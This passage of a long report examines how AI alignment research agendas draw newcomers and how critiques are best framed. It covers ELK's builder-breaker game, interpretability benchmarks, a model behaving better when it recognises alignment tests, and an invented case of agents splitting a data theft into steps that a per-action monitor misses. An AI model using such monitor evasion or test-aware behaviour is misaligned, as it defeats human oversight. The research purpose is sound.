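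Russell's group was also well funded, with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy when the Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley in 2016. But assistance games are hard to solve, because the robot has to plan for every goal the person might have. For years researchers mostly studied small examples, while companies adopted the simpler method of training a model to maximise a reward learned from human comparisons. That method is fairly close to the standard model Russell was criticising.

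Arb Research's short entry on assistance games lists five papers from 2025 and gives no staff estimate. One of them, by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues at Berkeley, presents an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft without being told which house they have in mind. It handles more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, a big advance on the earlier example of paper clips and staples. That advance took nine years and still came from the department where the agenda began.

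### First steps, skills and employers

Ideas were easier to test on the problems in *Concrete Problems* than on MIRI's, though MIRI's were at least as carefully stated. Someone testing a penalty for side effects could see whether the robot still broke the vase, while someone working on Solomonoff's predictor could spend months without knowing whether an idea was any good. Assistance games were in between. A student could solve a small one and check the answer, but that was still very far from building a useful assistant. By 2023 interpretability had exercises that took an afternoon as well as problems that could take years, and newcomers could move gradually from the exercises to the harder problems.

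The agendas also drew on groups of very different sizes. Thousands of people could already train a neural network in 2016, but far fewer knew enough mathematical logic to work on MIRI's problems. The size of the group depends partly on how a proposer describes the work. A reinforcement learning specialist could read *Concrete Problems* and find that their research on exploration already counted as safety research.

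All four agendas had money, so funding alone doesn't explain the differences. The number of places a newcomer could work may have mattered more. A mathematician who wanted to work full-time on MIRI's problems had few options besides MIRI, which kept much of its research private after 2017. By 2024 someone who enjoyed interpretability could apply to Anthropic, Google DeepMind, a start-up or a university group. These employers wanted people who understood neural networks, so a newcomer's time was less likely to be wasted if the agenda failed.

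An agenda's opening may matter less than what its proposers or others do next. *Zoom In* came out in 2020, but the shared library and the list of open problems that helped outsiders join didn't appear until 2022. It's unclear how much they helped, because Nanda published the list within weeks of ChatGPT's release, when many people were looking for a way into alignment research.

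## Building criticism into the research itself

Most of the criticism described so far came from outside the work, after it was finished. A research group can also attack its own proposals before building anything, or publish a test that a method might fail and that anyone can rerun. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, ran a whole project by attacking proposals on paper.

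### The guarded diamond

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People can watch the diamond through a camera, but the vault's defences are too complicated for them to operate, so they leave those to the AI. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera would show for a possible sequence of actions. People rate some of the forecast videos, and the AI learns to choose actions whose videos they would like.

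A video can look fine even though a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor must in some sense have computed that the tampering would happen. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of extracting that information. ARC wanted to train another component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

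The team treated this as a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker looks for a specific case in which the training would produce a bad one. The opening round went like this:

1. The builder suggests training the reporter on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. People can label these correctly, and the builder hopes that the reporter will stay honest in cases they can't follow.
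2. The breaker specifies how the predictor and the people reason. Both use a Bayes net, which is a set of variables linked by probabilities, but they use different variables. The predictor's variables might record what is at each point in space, while a person has a single variable for where the diamond is.
3. The builder describes the reporter they want. It translates the predictor's variables into the person's, for instance by checking every point for the diamond, and answers from the result.
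4. The breaker describes a reporter that the training might produce instead. It works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

People are always right about the easy cases, so the honest reporter and the imitator give the same answers there and get the same score. Training therefore doesn't favour the honest one. If a labeller makes a mistake, the imitator scores better because it copies the mistake.

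The builder's next proposal changes who does the labelling. One person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened. Suppose people could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and exploits flaw 9. An observer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the wrong answer, and training penalises it.

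The breaker replies with a more thorough imitator, which checks all hundred flaws before deciding what a person would believe. It catches everything the operator can come up with, so it again scores as well as the honest reporter. But a more capable AI might exploit a fact about transistors that no human knows. The thorough imitator would then report that the diamond is safe, even though the predictor had information showing that it wasn't.

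The builder made two more proposals to close that gap. The first was to have AI assistants teach people more science so they could label harder cases, but explaining a discovery to a human might take far more computing power than making it. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take much less computing power to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. The second was to find the best possible model of the world and have people adopt it. The breaker answered that this model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", so people couldn't use it to label anything they care about.

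To win, the breaker has to argue that the AI understands the question, that its answer is plainly false, and that it has the information to know this. Saying that something might go wrong isn't enough. Each successful counterexample then becomes a requirement for the next proposal, so even a failed proposal gives newcomers something to work on.

However, a counterexample only has to be possible, even if it is very unlikely. Christiano and colleagues chose this strict standard because they feared that a method which works on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. The drawback is that the game can rule out methods that would have worked in practice.

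### The prizes

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited anyone to play the builder. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that survived every counterexample found so far. An entrant only had to force the breaker to find a new counterexample, not solve the whole problem. One person who was ineligible for a prize estimated spending 20 to 30 hours on ELK and wrote proposals that would have earned $15,000. That makes ELK a doable problem in Fujimura's sense, at least for someone comfortable with the theory.

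In the first round of the ELK contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 of the proposals submitted before 14 January, which came from 25 people, and awarded $70,000 to eight of those people (*ELK First Round Contest Winners*). ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals across the whole contest. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody earned the $50,000 maximum.

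Sam Marks won a prize for proposing to use continuity in training, by penalising a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. For example, a thief might attempt a series of robberies, each time putting up a screen with a picture of the diamond twice as fast as before. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two camera frames. An honest reporter would give nearly the same answers about attempts nine and ten, while an imitator would suddenly switch from "stolen" to "safe". ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores facts as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes the stored state but reverses the fact, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

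The contest brought in fewer new ideas than the number of entries suggests. ARC praised several new tricks and counterexamples, but it had already considered most of the approaches and was surprised by how similar the entries were. Two of the winners, Carl Shulman and Holden Karnofsky, were also not outsiders, since the original report had thanked them for their comments.

The contest looks better as a way of finding people. Jacob Hilton, one of the winners, later joined ARC and is now its vice-president of research. Hoagy Cunningham went on to lead one of the two 2023 papers that introduced sparse autoencoders for language models, and Marks now works at Anthropic on finding hidden goals. They might well have done this without the contest, since people who enter an alignment contest are already interested in alignment.

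### From the diamond to explaining networks

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped that within a year they would either make significant progress towards a solution or clearly understand why the problem was hard. By the end of 2022 they had changed their approach. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed explaining why the predictor normally expects to see the diamond, then flagging any case where it expects this for a different reason.

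That requires explaining neural networks, which became the agenda. ARC now looks for ways to predict a network's behaviour from its weights at least as accurately as running it on many samples would. The *Heuristic explanations* entry in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, a survey of research agendas, estimates that one to ten people work on this full time.

Outsiders, meanwhile, studied ELK experimentally. In December 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues at Berkeley published a closely related method for finding what a language model treats as true, without labels. It looks for a direction in the model's internal activity that assigns a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1. A year later, researchers at Google DeepMind, including ELK prize winner Vikrant Varma, made the method fail by adding "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of each example. It often found the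 direction that separated the "banana" examples from the "shed" examples, because that distinction satisfies the same requirement.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes another outside project and credits ARC's report with identifying the problem. EleutherAI trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then used probes to recover the right answers.

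*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) recalls that ELK made philosophical sense but was hard to translate into experiments on existing models. ARC's newer work may be easier to join. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that the aim of matching the accuracy of sampling has produced many concrete technical problems to work on. ARC has also started a contest to improve its estimates for small random networks. The judges can check an estimate by running the network, whereas in the 2022 contest they had to make many fuzzy decisions about who had won.

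Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 after working on AI safety for the US government. In *Returning to ARC*, he puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete at about 10%. The plan depends on explanations being not much harder to find than the behaviour they explain, which he considers less likely than not. He also thinks that if the bet fails, there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months, which is a clearer stopping point than most alignment agendas have.

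### Problems that are easy to state

Wentworth objected to Christiano that people who work only on problems they can already state will miss the others. The same objection applies to this method. A breaker needs a specific case to win, so problems that nobody can yet describe never come up. ARC narrowed the problem further by considering only questions with a clearly right answer, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The contest then paid for proposals that survived a written list of counterexamples, and ARC acknowledged that some interesting ideas won nothing because they failed against that list.

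The field as a whole leans the same way. Arb Research says it tries to include early, unclear work in its survey but mostly ends up with "legible work on legible problems".

The game did help make one vague problem precise. Researchers had worried for about ten years that an AI's concepts might not match human ones. ARC reached a precise version only after three training strategies had failed, when the breaker described a model of the world with no diamond in it. This is close to Wentworth's advice to look for a definition of the problem that keeps appearing in different plans. The game is much less useful for problems that don't arise from a particular plan, such as companies racing each other.

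A problem can also be easy to state but hard to check. In a 2026 post on automating alignment research, Anthropic chose to work on failures that already have public benchmarks, and named ELK as an example of a hard-to-supervise task. As AI agents do more of the research, the bias may shift towards problems that a computer can score.

### Checking pictures that explain a network

Some critics publish a test instead of a counterexample. An influential early test concerned saliency maps, which are meant to show the parts of an image that mattered most to a neural network's decision. A map for a photo of a bird might highlight the beak and wings. Even when a map looks convincing, it's hard to tell whether the method is working, because nobody knows what the correct map should be.

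In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues avoided this problem with two tests. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output, and regenerated the maps. The network could no longer recognise anything, so a map that explained its decisions should have changed completely. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels and compared the resulting maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

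Some methods passed, including plain gradients, which measure how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. Guided backpropagation, a popular method that made sharper pictures, failed because its maps looked almost the same after the researchers scrambled the network's upper layers. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, produced similar pictures, so the maps were apparently showing the outlines of objects.

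Anyone with a trained network could repeat the test. In 2021 Nishanth Arun and colleagues applied the weight-scrambling check and several others to eight saliency methods for medical images, and every method failed at least one check. The test was also specific enough for defenders to dispute. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued the same year that some of the original failures came from the choice of images and tasks, and built simple tasks to show it.

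Been Kim, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, had also helped create SmoothGrad, one of the methods it tested, so the criticism came partly from within the field.

### AxBench

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with the features they find. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) tested them on two practical jobs, detecting a concept in a text and steering a model towards it. The tests used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and two versions of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. The autoencoders came from Gemma Scope, the collection Google DeepMind released in 2024.

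For the detection test, a language model wrote some texts that included each concept and some that didn't. Some of the texts without the concept deliberately used a related word in a different sense to cause confusion. A method's score is the chance that it ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it.

For steering, the model had to follow ordinary instructions while bringing in the concept. Another model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

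3 / (1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c*),

which falls to zero if any of the three is zero. If someone asks for a soup recipe and the model writes a fluent tribute to the bridge with no recipe, it scores 2, 0 and 2, and gets nothing. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5.

These are the averages that Wu and colleagues report:

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
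| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own new method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in average activity | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Asking the model to mention the bridge worked more than five times as well as turning up the autoencoder's bridge feature. Another method, which takes almost no computing power, also beat the autoencoder on both tasks. It subtracts the average activity for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it.

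The detection scores are weaker evidence against the autoencoder. Wu and colleagues used automatically written descriptions to decide which feature stood for which concept. When they used labelled examples to choose the feature instead, the autoencoder's score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of its poor result came from bad descriptions. The test also can't be very hard, since counting words scores 0.914 on it. However, choosing better features didn't help with steering.

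The team had an interest in the outcome, because its own method did much better than the autoencoders. But it released the data and code, which others could use to argue back. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) did so sixteen months later in *Steering LLMs?*. When they selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure, the autoencoders came close to LoRA's steering score. This is a real improvement, though LoRA itself was well behind prompting in the 2025 results. Both sides accepted the same measure, unlike most of the economists in the comment studies.

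### Google DeepMind tests its own tools

Two months after AxBench, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of the same autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect prompts in which a user asked for something harmful, including those disguised with a jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's safety training). They chose a task where they thought autoencoders would have an advantage. A classifier that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples, so it should work better on new kinds of prompts.

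The researchers trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 of a different kind, with jailbreaks they hadn't seen. The researchers also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

The baseline was an ordinary linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations. It scored over 0.999 on the new prompts, on the same scale as AxBench's detection test. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. One using about twenty features could, but it did noticeably worse than the probe on the new prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

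Smith and colleagues also trained a probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity. Using the reconstruction lowered the score on the new prompts by 0.04 to 0.05 points, which suggests that the autoencoder discarded some of the relevant information.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because the linear probe also benefited from data they had helped clean. While examining the autoencoders' features, the team found one that responded to question marks, and realised that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. The researchers then removed this and other giveaways from the data. Outsiders can't rerun the test exactly, because some of the prompts came from an internal Google dataset.

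This result was only one of the team's reasons for stopping work on autoencoders. The team also cited several others, including AxBench and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which two of the DeepMind researchers had co-written. That study tested autoencoders on a wide range of probing tasks and found that simpler methods could match them. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that the researchers "really wanted SAEs to win", but that promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong enough baseline.

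Training on cases that people can label and hoping the result carries over is roughly the strategy that ARC's breaker defeated in the opening round of the builder–breaker method. It worked almost perfectly for the probe, but the researchers could check the labels on the new prompts too. They therefore weren't testing the case ARC was worried about, in which nobody can tell whether the diamond is there.

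### The pragmatic turn and the replies

In December 2025 the same Google DeepMind team announced a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It replaced complete reverse-engineering as its main aim with pragmatic interpretability, which uses measurable stand-in tasks. The team recommends trying the simplest methods first and limiting open-ended exploration to about two weeks before looking for such a task.

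Much of the argument is self-criticism. The Google DeepMind team had spent much of 2024 making autoencoders that reconstructed a model's activity more accurately with fewer features. Looking back, the team says that nobody knew how much a given improvement on these measures mattered, and that it learned far more once it tried to use the autoencoders for something.

Its main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model never misbehaved on some alignment tests, but also that it had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for that recognition from the model's internal activity, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did no better. The result also limits what AxBench shows about steering. Prompting may be the best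 way to make a cooperative model talk about a bridge, but it is less useful on a model that suspects it is being tested.

Leo Gao of OpenAI replied within days with a defence of the older aim, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which points to recent progress in finding simpler circuits, partly by training networks with most of their connections removed. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* also defends that aim. It argues that interpretability has drawbacks that simpler methods don't, so comparing methods by their results favours those that improve scores over those that produce understanding.

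In the comments on DeepMind's post, Richard Ngo objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful, let alone within ten years. He thought much of the safety field had stopped trying to solve alignment, and saw pragmatic interpretability as another step in that direction, though more principled than most. Rohin Shah, who works at DeepMind, replied that nearly all progress comes from modest steps and that such steps could greatly reduce the danger. They gradually found they disagreed about whether engineering without a deeper theory reliably helps.

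Google DeepMind had anticipated some of this. It accepted that curiosity-driven research might produce the biggest breakthroughs and wanted some researchers to keep doing it, but thought too many already were. It also argued that a test can measure understanding. For example, one team can hide a goal in a model and ask another team to find it. This is a good answer for projects that are ready for such a test, but a weaker one for very young projects. Sparse autoencoders for language models were only about eighteen months old when DeepMind published its negative results, and Lakatos would probably have given them longer.

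In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo* as a test for researchers who think a complete understanding of neural networks is within reach. It is a collection of small trained networks that nobody had fully explained. Each has fewer than 1,500 parameters, so researchers can study them on a laptop.

### Whether it mattered who the critics were

The DeepMind results were somewhat more convincing because the team had trained and released the autoencoders, so it had reason to want them to work and knew how to test them fairly. Similarly, in experiments by Eriksson and Simpson, belief in a finding fell sharply once its original authors conceded. However, researchers at Anthropic, not DeepMind, had introduced the method, and they found a slight advantage for autoencoders in detecting biology-related misuse, as Smith and colleagues acknowledged.

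AxBench is a natural comparison because outsiders with a rival method tested the same autoencoders two months earlier and reached a similar verdict. Nobody has measured which publication changed more minds, and the effects are hard to separate because the DeepMind team had already read AxBench and cited it as one of its reasons.

The reception has several other possible explanations. By March 2025, the negative results were coming out around the same time. Readers could also switch to linear probes, which take little compute and which most of them already knew how to train. The team worked at a famous company, and the team's leader, Neel Nanda, was still supervising fellows, who might have changed projects whether or not the argument convinced them.

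It's also unclear how many people left. Despite the criticism, Arb Research's estimate of the number of people working on sparse autoencoders rose between its 2024 and 2025 editions. The estimates are rough and some of the work was under way before March, but they are more consistent with the weak effect of critical letters than with a mass departure. DeepMind itself released a second Gemma Scope collection three weeks after announcing its new direction. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety estimates that 30 to 60 people work full time on pragmatic interpretability, but it came out about two weeks after the announcement, so most of them must have been doing similar work already.

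Critics who didn't build a method can ask someone who did to check their test of it. Wu and colleagues, for example, thanked Nanda for suggestions on how to choose autoencoder features. This made it harder to dismiss AxBench as the work of rivals who didn't know how to use autoencoders.

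## Ordering and wording the proposal

A proposer who has a criticism, a result and a few open questions still has to decide what goes on the first page. Linguists have described in detail how researchers usually write that page, but far fewer people have tested whether one kind of opening works better than another. Most advice therefore comes from patterns in published work.

### The usual shape of an introduction

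The linguist John Swales found that writers tend to make three moves in the introduction to a research paper. First, they establish a territory by reviewing earlier work and often by explaining why the topic matters. Next, they establish a niche by showing that the earlier work leaves something to be done. Finally, they occupy the niche by announcing the new research. In the textbook extract *Introductions to RA*, Swales explains this pattern as a response to competition for research space and for readers.

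*Research Article Introductions in Cultural Studies* includes a summary of the 1990 version of this model, which has four ways of establishing the niche. For the hidden-goal probe, they might look like this:

- *Counter-claiming*: "Existing probes don't detect hidden goals. They detect the wording of their training examples."
- *Indicating a gap*: "Nobody has tested probes on models that picked up a hidden goal by accident."
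- *Question-raising*: "Does a probe still work when a model has two conflicting goals?"
- *Continuing a tradition*: "Earlier probes detected lies, and we extend them to hidden goals."

Only the counter-claim contradicts another researcher. But any of the four openings could be followed by ten pages of method, so a proposal that opens with a counter-claim can still be construction-first.

According to UBC's *Thesis Introductions in English CARS Model* (2024), counter-claiming is somewhat unusual in theses because their writers are still apprentices. Swales's textbook version leaves it out and offers students the other three options. This is probably sensible for a student whose examiners may include the person being criticised. A newcomer to alignment has a similar reason for caution, since they may well be hoping for a job with the people they criticise.

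Swales was describing what writers do. The model doesn't show that readers would ignore a paper that did something else.

### Claims that contradict the reader

In *That's Interesting!*, the sociologist Murray Davis (1971) tried to explain why people notice some theories and forget others. He examined famous social theories and concluded that each denied something its audience took for granted, and that all of them could be put in the form "What seems to be X is in reality non-X". Émile Durkheim, for example, argued that suicide, which people thought of as an individual act, was really a feature of societies. Readers answer "That's obvious" to a theory that only confirms what they already believe, and "So what?" to one that contradicts their beliefs but gives them no reason to change what they are doing.

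Davis chose theories that were already widely known, so he couldn't tell how many forgotten theories had also contradicted their audiences. He also thought that a theory's truth had very little to do with its impact, and that a theory could remain interesting after someone had refuted it. A proposer whose opening attracts attention therefore shouldn't take that attention as a sign that the proposal is right.

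Davis's comments on critical theories are more useful here. He thought that young disciplines develop by finding order in things that seemed chaotic, and that attacks on an accepted account belong to older disciplines that have stagnated. Such an attack is interesting only if people generally accept the account, and the attacker nearly always offers a replacement. Alignment is young and its researchers agree on little, so the claim that monitoring won't work will strike many of them as obvious and others as absurd. By Davis's reasoning, the claim that five particular failures of monitoring have the same cause might interest more of them.

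A proposer can also contradict readers' assumptions without attacking anyone. If most researchers assume that finding a hidden goal is slow, a probe that finds one quickly would show that the assumption is wrong and give them something new to do. Davis left findings and models out of his analysis, though he said they could be interesting too, so he gives no reason to think a bold claim would interest readers more than a working probe.

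Alvesson and Sandberg, in *Generating Research Questions Through Problematization* (2011), turned the idea into advice for management researchers. They objected that the usual ways of choosing a research question lead people to look for gaps in existing theories. They recommended identifying and challenging the assumptions behind a body of work, then building new questions on the result, because they thought this was more likely to produce influential theories.

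Someone filling a gap might test existing probes on a larger model, while a researcher following Alvesson and Sandberg might notice that most of this work treats a hidden goal as one thing stored in one place, and ask what a probe would find if the "goal" were only a collection of habits. The second question is better, but it's harder for a newcomer to work on because the available test models each contain one deliberately planted goal, so they would have to build different models first. Challenging assumptions also isn't necessary for an important result, as most of the Breakthrough of the Year papers show.

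### What is wrong, what to do and why join

Sociologists who study protest movements deal with a more demanding kind of persuasion, because a movement needs people to give up their evenings. In 1988 David Snow and Robert Benford divided the work of persuading them into three tasks:

- *Diagnostic framing* means identifying a problem and who or what is to blame for it.
- *Prognostic framing* means proposing what to do about it.
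- *Motivational framing* means giving people a reason to take part themselves.

For an agenda on monitoring AI agents, the diagnosis might be that monitors miss data thefts that several agents carry out together. The remedy might be to link all actions that involve the same file. The proposer could motivate readers by pointing out that they can test their own monitors for this fault in an afternoon. A purely critical paper usually provides only the diagnosis.

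Blame is also riskier in a small research field than in a protest movement. Protesters don't need to recruit the directors of the oil company they blame, but the people who built the faulty monitor may be the ones best able to work on a new one, so it is safer to blame a design choice.

The evidence that framing makes a difference was thin for a long time. In *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective*, Benford (1997) admitted that he and his colleagues had not shown that frames affect whether people mobilise. They tended to start with a successful movement, look at how its activists had framed the issue, and assume that the framing had caused the success. They had named dozens of frames but had studied hardly any that failed.

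Daniel Cress and Snow later made the kind of comparison Benford wanted, studying 15 organisations of homeless people in eight American cities. They found that a clear diagnosis and a clear remedy were important for winning concessions. Those concessions came from city officials, though, so the finding may not apply to a new agenda, which needs recruits. The three tasks are still a useful checklist, because they make it easy to see when a draft has four pages on the problem and one line on what to do.

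### Whether critics seem cleverer

A proposer might hope that opening with harsh criticism will at least make them look clever. Teresa Amabile tested this in *Brilliant but Cruel* (1983), with two experiments using book reviews from the *New York Times*. Some were excerpts from real positive and negative reviews, and others were edited to change whether the reviewer approved of the book while keeping the content the same. Participants then rated the reviewers.

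Participants rated negative reviewers as more intelligent, competent and expert than positive reviewers, but much less likeable. According to the abstract, reproduced in the blog post *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent than positive people?*, this held even when independent judges thought the positive review was better and more forceful. Psychologists cited by Kervyn (2016) found a similar trade-off in other settings, which they called the compensation effect. When people compare two targets and judge one more competent, they tend to judge it less warm.

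In a 1982 study, Amabile and Ann Glazebrook found that people gave harsher evaluations when they felt insecure about their intellectual standing or expected a higher-status audience. Justin Berg describes the study in a chapter of *Creativity at Work* (2020), edited by Reiter-Palmon, Fisher and Mueller. An unknown researcher writing for famous ones is in both positions, and should probably reread the draft for undue harshness.

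Neither the abstract nor Berg's chapter gives the number of participants, and there doesn't seem to be a published direct replication. *Are Critics More Credible?* (Kim and Goodman, 2023), the closest recent work, suggests the opposite. Its twelve studies of online reviews found that people mostly thought negative reviewers were less credible, on a measure that combined expertise and trustworthiness. In one study of 347 students, a reviewer who gave a blender one star received an average credibility rating of 3.60, compared with 4.31 for a reviewer who gave it five.

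Kim and Goodman explain this by proposing that readers expect reviews to be positive and distrust people who break the pattern. They tested this with 372 students by comparing products that people usually praise, such as chocolates, with services that people usually complain about, such as public parking. For the products, negative reviewers scored 3.94 and positive ones 4.61. For the services, the scores barely differed, at 4.21 and 4.24.

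This may reconcile the two sets of results, since people expect a book critic to find fault. If so, a critical opening would hurt an alignment researcher less in a forum thread where everyone is arguing than in an announcement of a new agenda, where readers expect to hear about the agenda. However, this is a guess based on experiments about blenders and parking, and none of the experiments above measured whether anyone wanted to work with the critic.

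Looking clever also doesn't mean judging well. Berg asked circus professionals to predict how audiences would like new acts. Managers judged the acts more harshly than people who create acts did, but predicted their success no better than an average layperson. The creators predicted the success of one another's acts more accurately than the managers did.

Criticism can still have a strong effect on expert readers. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* reports two experiments in which experts scored research proposals and then saw other experts' scores. They changed their own scores more after seeing lower scores than after seeing scores that were higher by a similar amount, and the lower scores led them to look for more weaknesses. Researchers who encourage readers to look for faults in a rival's method should expect them to look for faults in the replacement too.

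### Drafting the criticism

Davis noticed that social research usually follows a standard form. The author states what people have long thought, says it is false, spends most of the work proving that, and ends by telling readers how to change their research. Davis describes an author who writes for an imagined audience and infers its assumptions from the literature. In a field of several hundred people, a proposer can instead ask readers what they assume.

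The following procedure does that. In its invented example, a company has built StepCheck, a monitor that reads each action by an AI agent and blocks the ones that look dangerous.

1. **State the rival view as its author would.** This includes the reason for it. StepCheck judges one action at a time because that is quick enough to block an action before it happens. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport recommended restating an opponent's position until the opponent is satisfied with it, and most unfair summaries fail because they leave out the reason.
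2. **Quote the sentence that the criticism depends on.** If the developers never wrote that StepCheck can handle teams of agents, the proposer can't accuse them of claiming it. The accurate criticism is that they didn't test it on teams.
3. **Ask the author to check the passage.** A few paragraphs and a week's deadline are enough. The question should be whether the description is right and whether the method really fails on this case, since asking the author to agree with the conclusion invites a long argument. Soares mostly skipped this step, and several of the researchers he had portrayed then corrected him in public.
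4. **Name one concrete failure.** For example, one agent copies a customer list to a temporary folder, another compresses the folder, and a third uploads it to an outside server as a "test file". StepCheck blocks none of the three actions. The proposer should also report how many cases they tried, or readers will reasonably suspect that this was the only one that worked.
5. **Show what the new approach does on the same case.** Its costs belong here as well. A monitor that links the three actions might catch the theft only after the second one, and might raise more false alarms.

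The developers' reply to step 3 can invalidate the criticism. They might answer that they fixed the problem last month, which is annoying but much better to learn before publication. If they don't reply, the proposer can report having asked, without suggesting that silence means agreement.

Step 5 sometimes fails because the new approach misses the theft too. The proposer then has a good test case but no solution, and can publish the test case as an open problem.

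The procedure suits criticism of a particular method, but not an argument that a whole field is working on the wrong thing, because no single case could show that. Nobody has tested whether proposals written this way attract more people. The main reason to use it is that it prevents known mistakes.

### Two openings for the same agenda

Here is a critique-first opening for the invented agenda:

> Companies that use teams of AI agents rely on monitors that evaluate one action at a time. This cannot work, because an agent can always divide a theft into steps that each look harmless, and more capable agents will find divisions that no such monitor can catch. Efforts to improve these monitors, including StepCheck, are therefore refining a tool that will fail when it matters most. We need monitors that evaluate what a whole team is doing. This paper explains why current approaches fall short and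 sketches what a better one would require.

And here is a construction-first opening:

> StepCheck judges an AI agent's actions one at a time so that it can block them before they happen. It caught 37 of 40 thefts by a single agent, but only 9 when we divided the same thefts among three agents. We present FileTrail, which groups actions that involve the same file and judges each group. It caught 31 of the divided thefts, though it raised false alarms on 6 of 100 ordinary jobs, compared with StepCheck's 2. The code and all the test cases run on a laptop. We don't yet know how to follow information that an agent has rewritten in its own words.

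The critique-first version would probably get more comments, because it denies something that many companies assume, and readers find "this cannot work" hard to leave unanswered. It also raises a possibility that the other version leaves out: capable agents could defeat every monitor of this kind, including FileTrail. If that is true, it matters more than the difference between 9 and 31.

But the opening doesn't support it. "Always" and "no such monitor" are guesses about future agents, and readers may remember them as findings, as they did with Minsky and Papert's guess about many-layered networks. Even a convinced reader still has to design a new monitor from a sketch. StepCheck's developers, who know the most about the subject, read in the first paragraph that they are wasting their time.

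The construction-first version also contains a criticism, arguably a more damaging one, because a drop from 37 to 9 is hard to explain away. The developers could respond by running FileTrail alongside StepCheck, without having to admit that StepCheck was a mistake. Someone else could try to reduce the false alarms or work on the rewritten information. This version never explains why the problem is urgent, but one more sentence would fix that, perhaps about how many companies now let agents work in teams.

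A proposer who hasn't built FileTrail could still improve the critique by replacing "this cannot work" with the drop from 37 to 9, releasing the 80 test cases, and asking readers to beat StepCheck's score on the divided thefts. The proposal would still mainly be an argument against an existing method, but it would include a starter problem, one small enough for a newcomer to begin straight away.

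### A toy model

A simple calculation shows how much the starter problem might matter. Suppose that

adopters = readers × share persuaded × share able to start.

"Able to start" means that the work is a doable problem for that reader, in Fujimura's sense. All the numbers below are invented.

| Opening | Readers | Share persuaded | Share able to start | Adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 8 |
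| Construction | 400 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Critique with a starter problem | 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 40 |

The plain critique persuades 400 people, four times as many as the construction, but only 8 of them (2%) can start work. Adding a starter problem raises that share to 10% and the number of adopters to 40. At 5%, the critique would match the construction's 20 adopters (1,000 × 0.4 × 0.05).

The ranking depends on the inputs. The last row assumes the critique keeps all its readers after the author replaces the fierce claims with test cases. If the calmer version reached only 500 people and persuaded 30% of them, it would have 500 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 15 adopters, fewer than the construction would have. The totals are also too high for a field as small as alignment. Dividing them by eight gives more believable totals of 1, 2.5 and 5.

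A more serious problem is that "persuaded" means different things in different rows. Readers of the critique may be persuaded that StepCheck fails, while readers of the construction are persuaded that FileTrail is worth trying. Many people could accept the criticism and then work on something unrelated, so 0.4 is probably too high.

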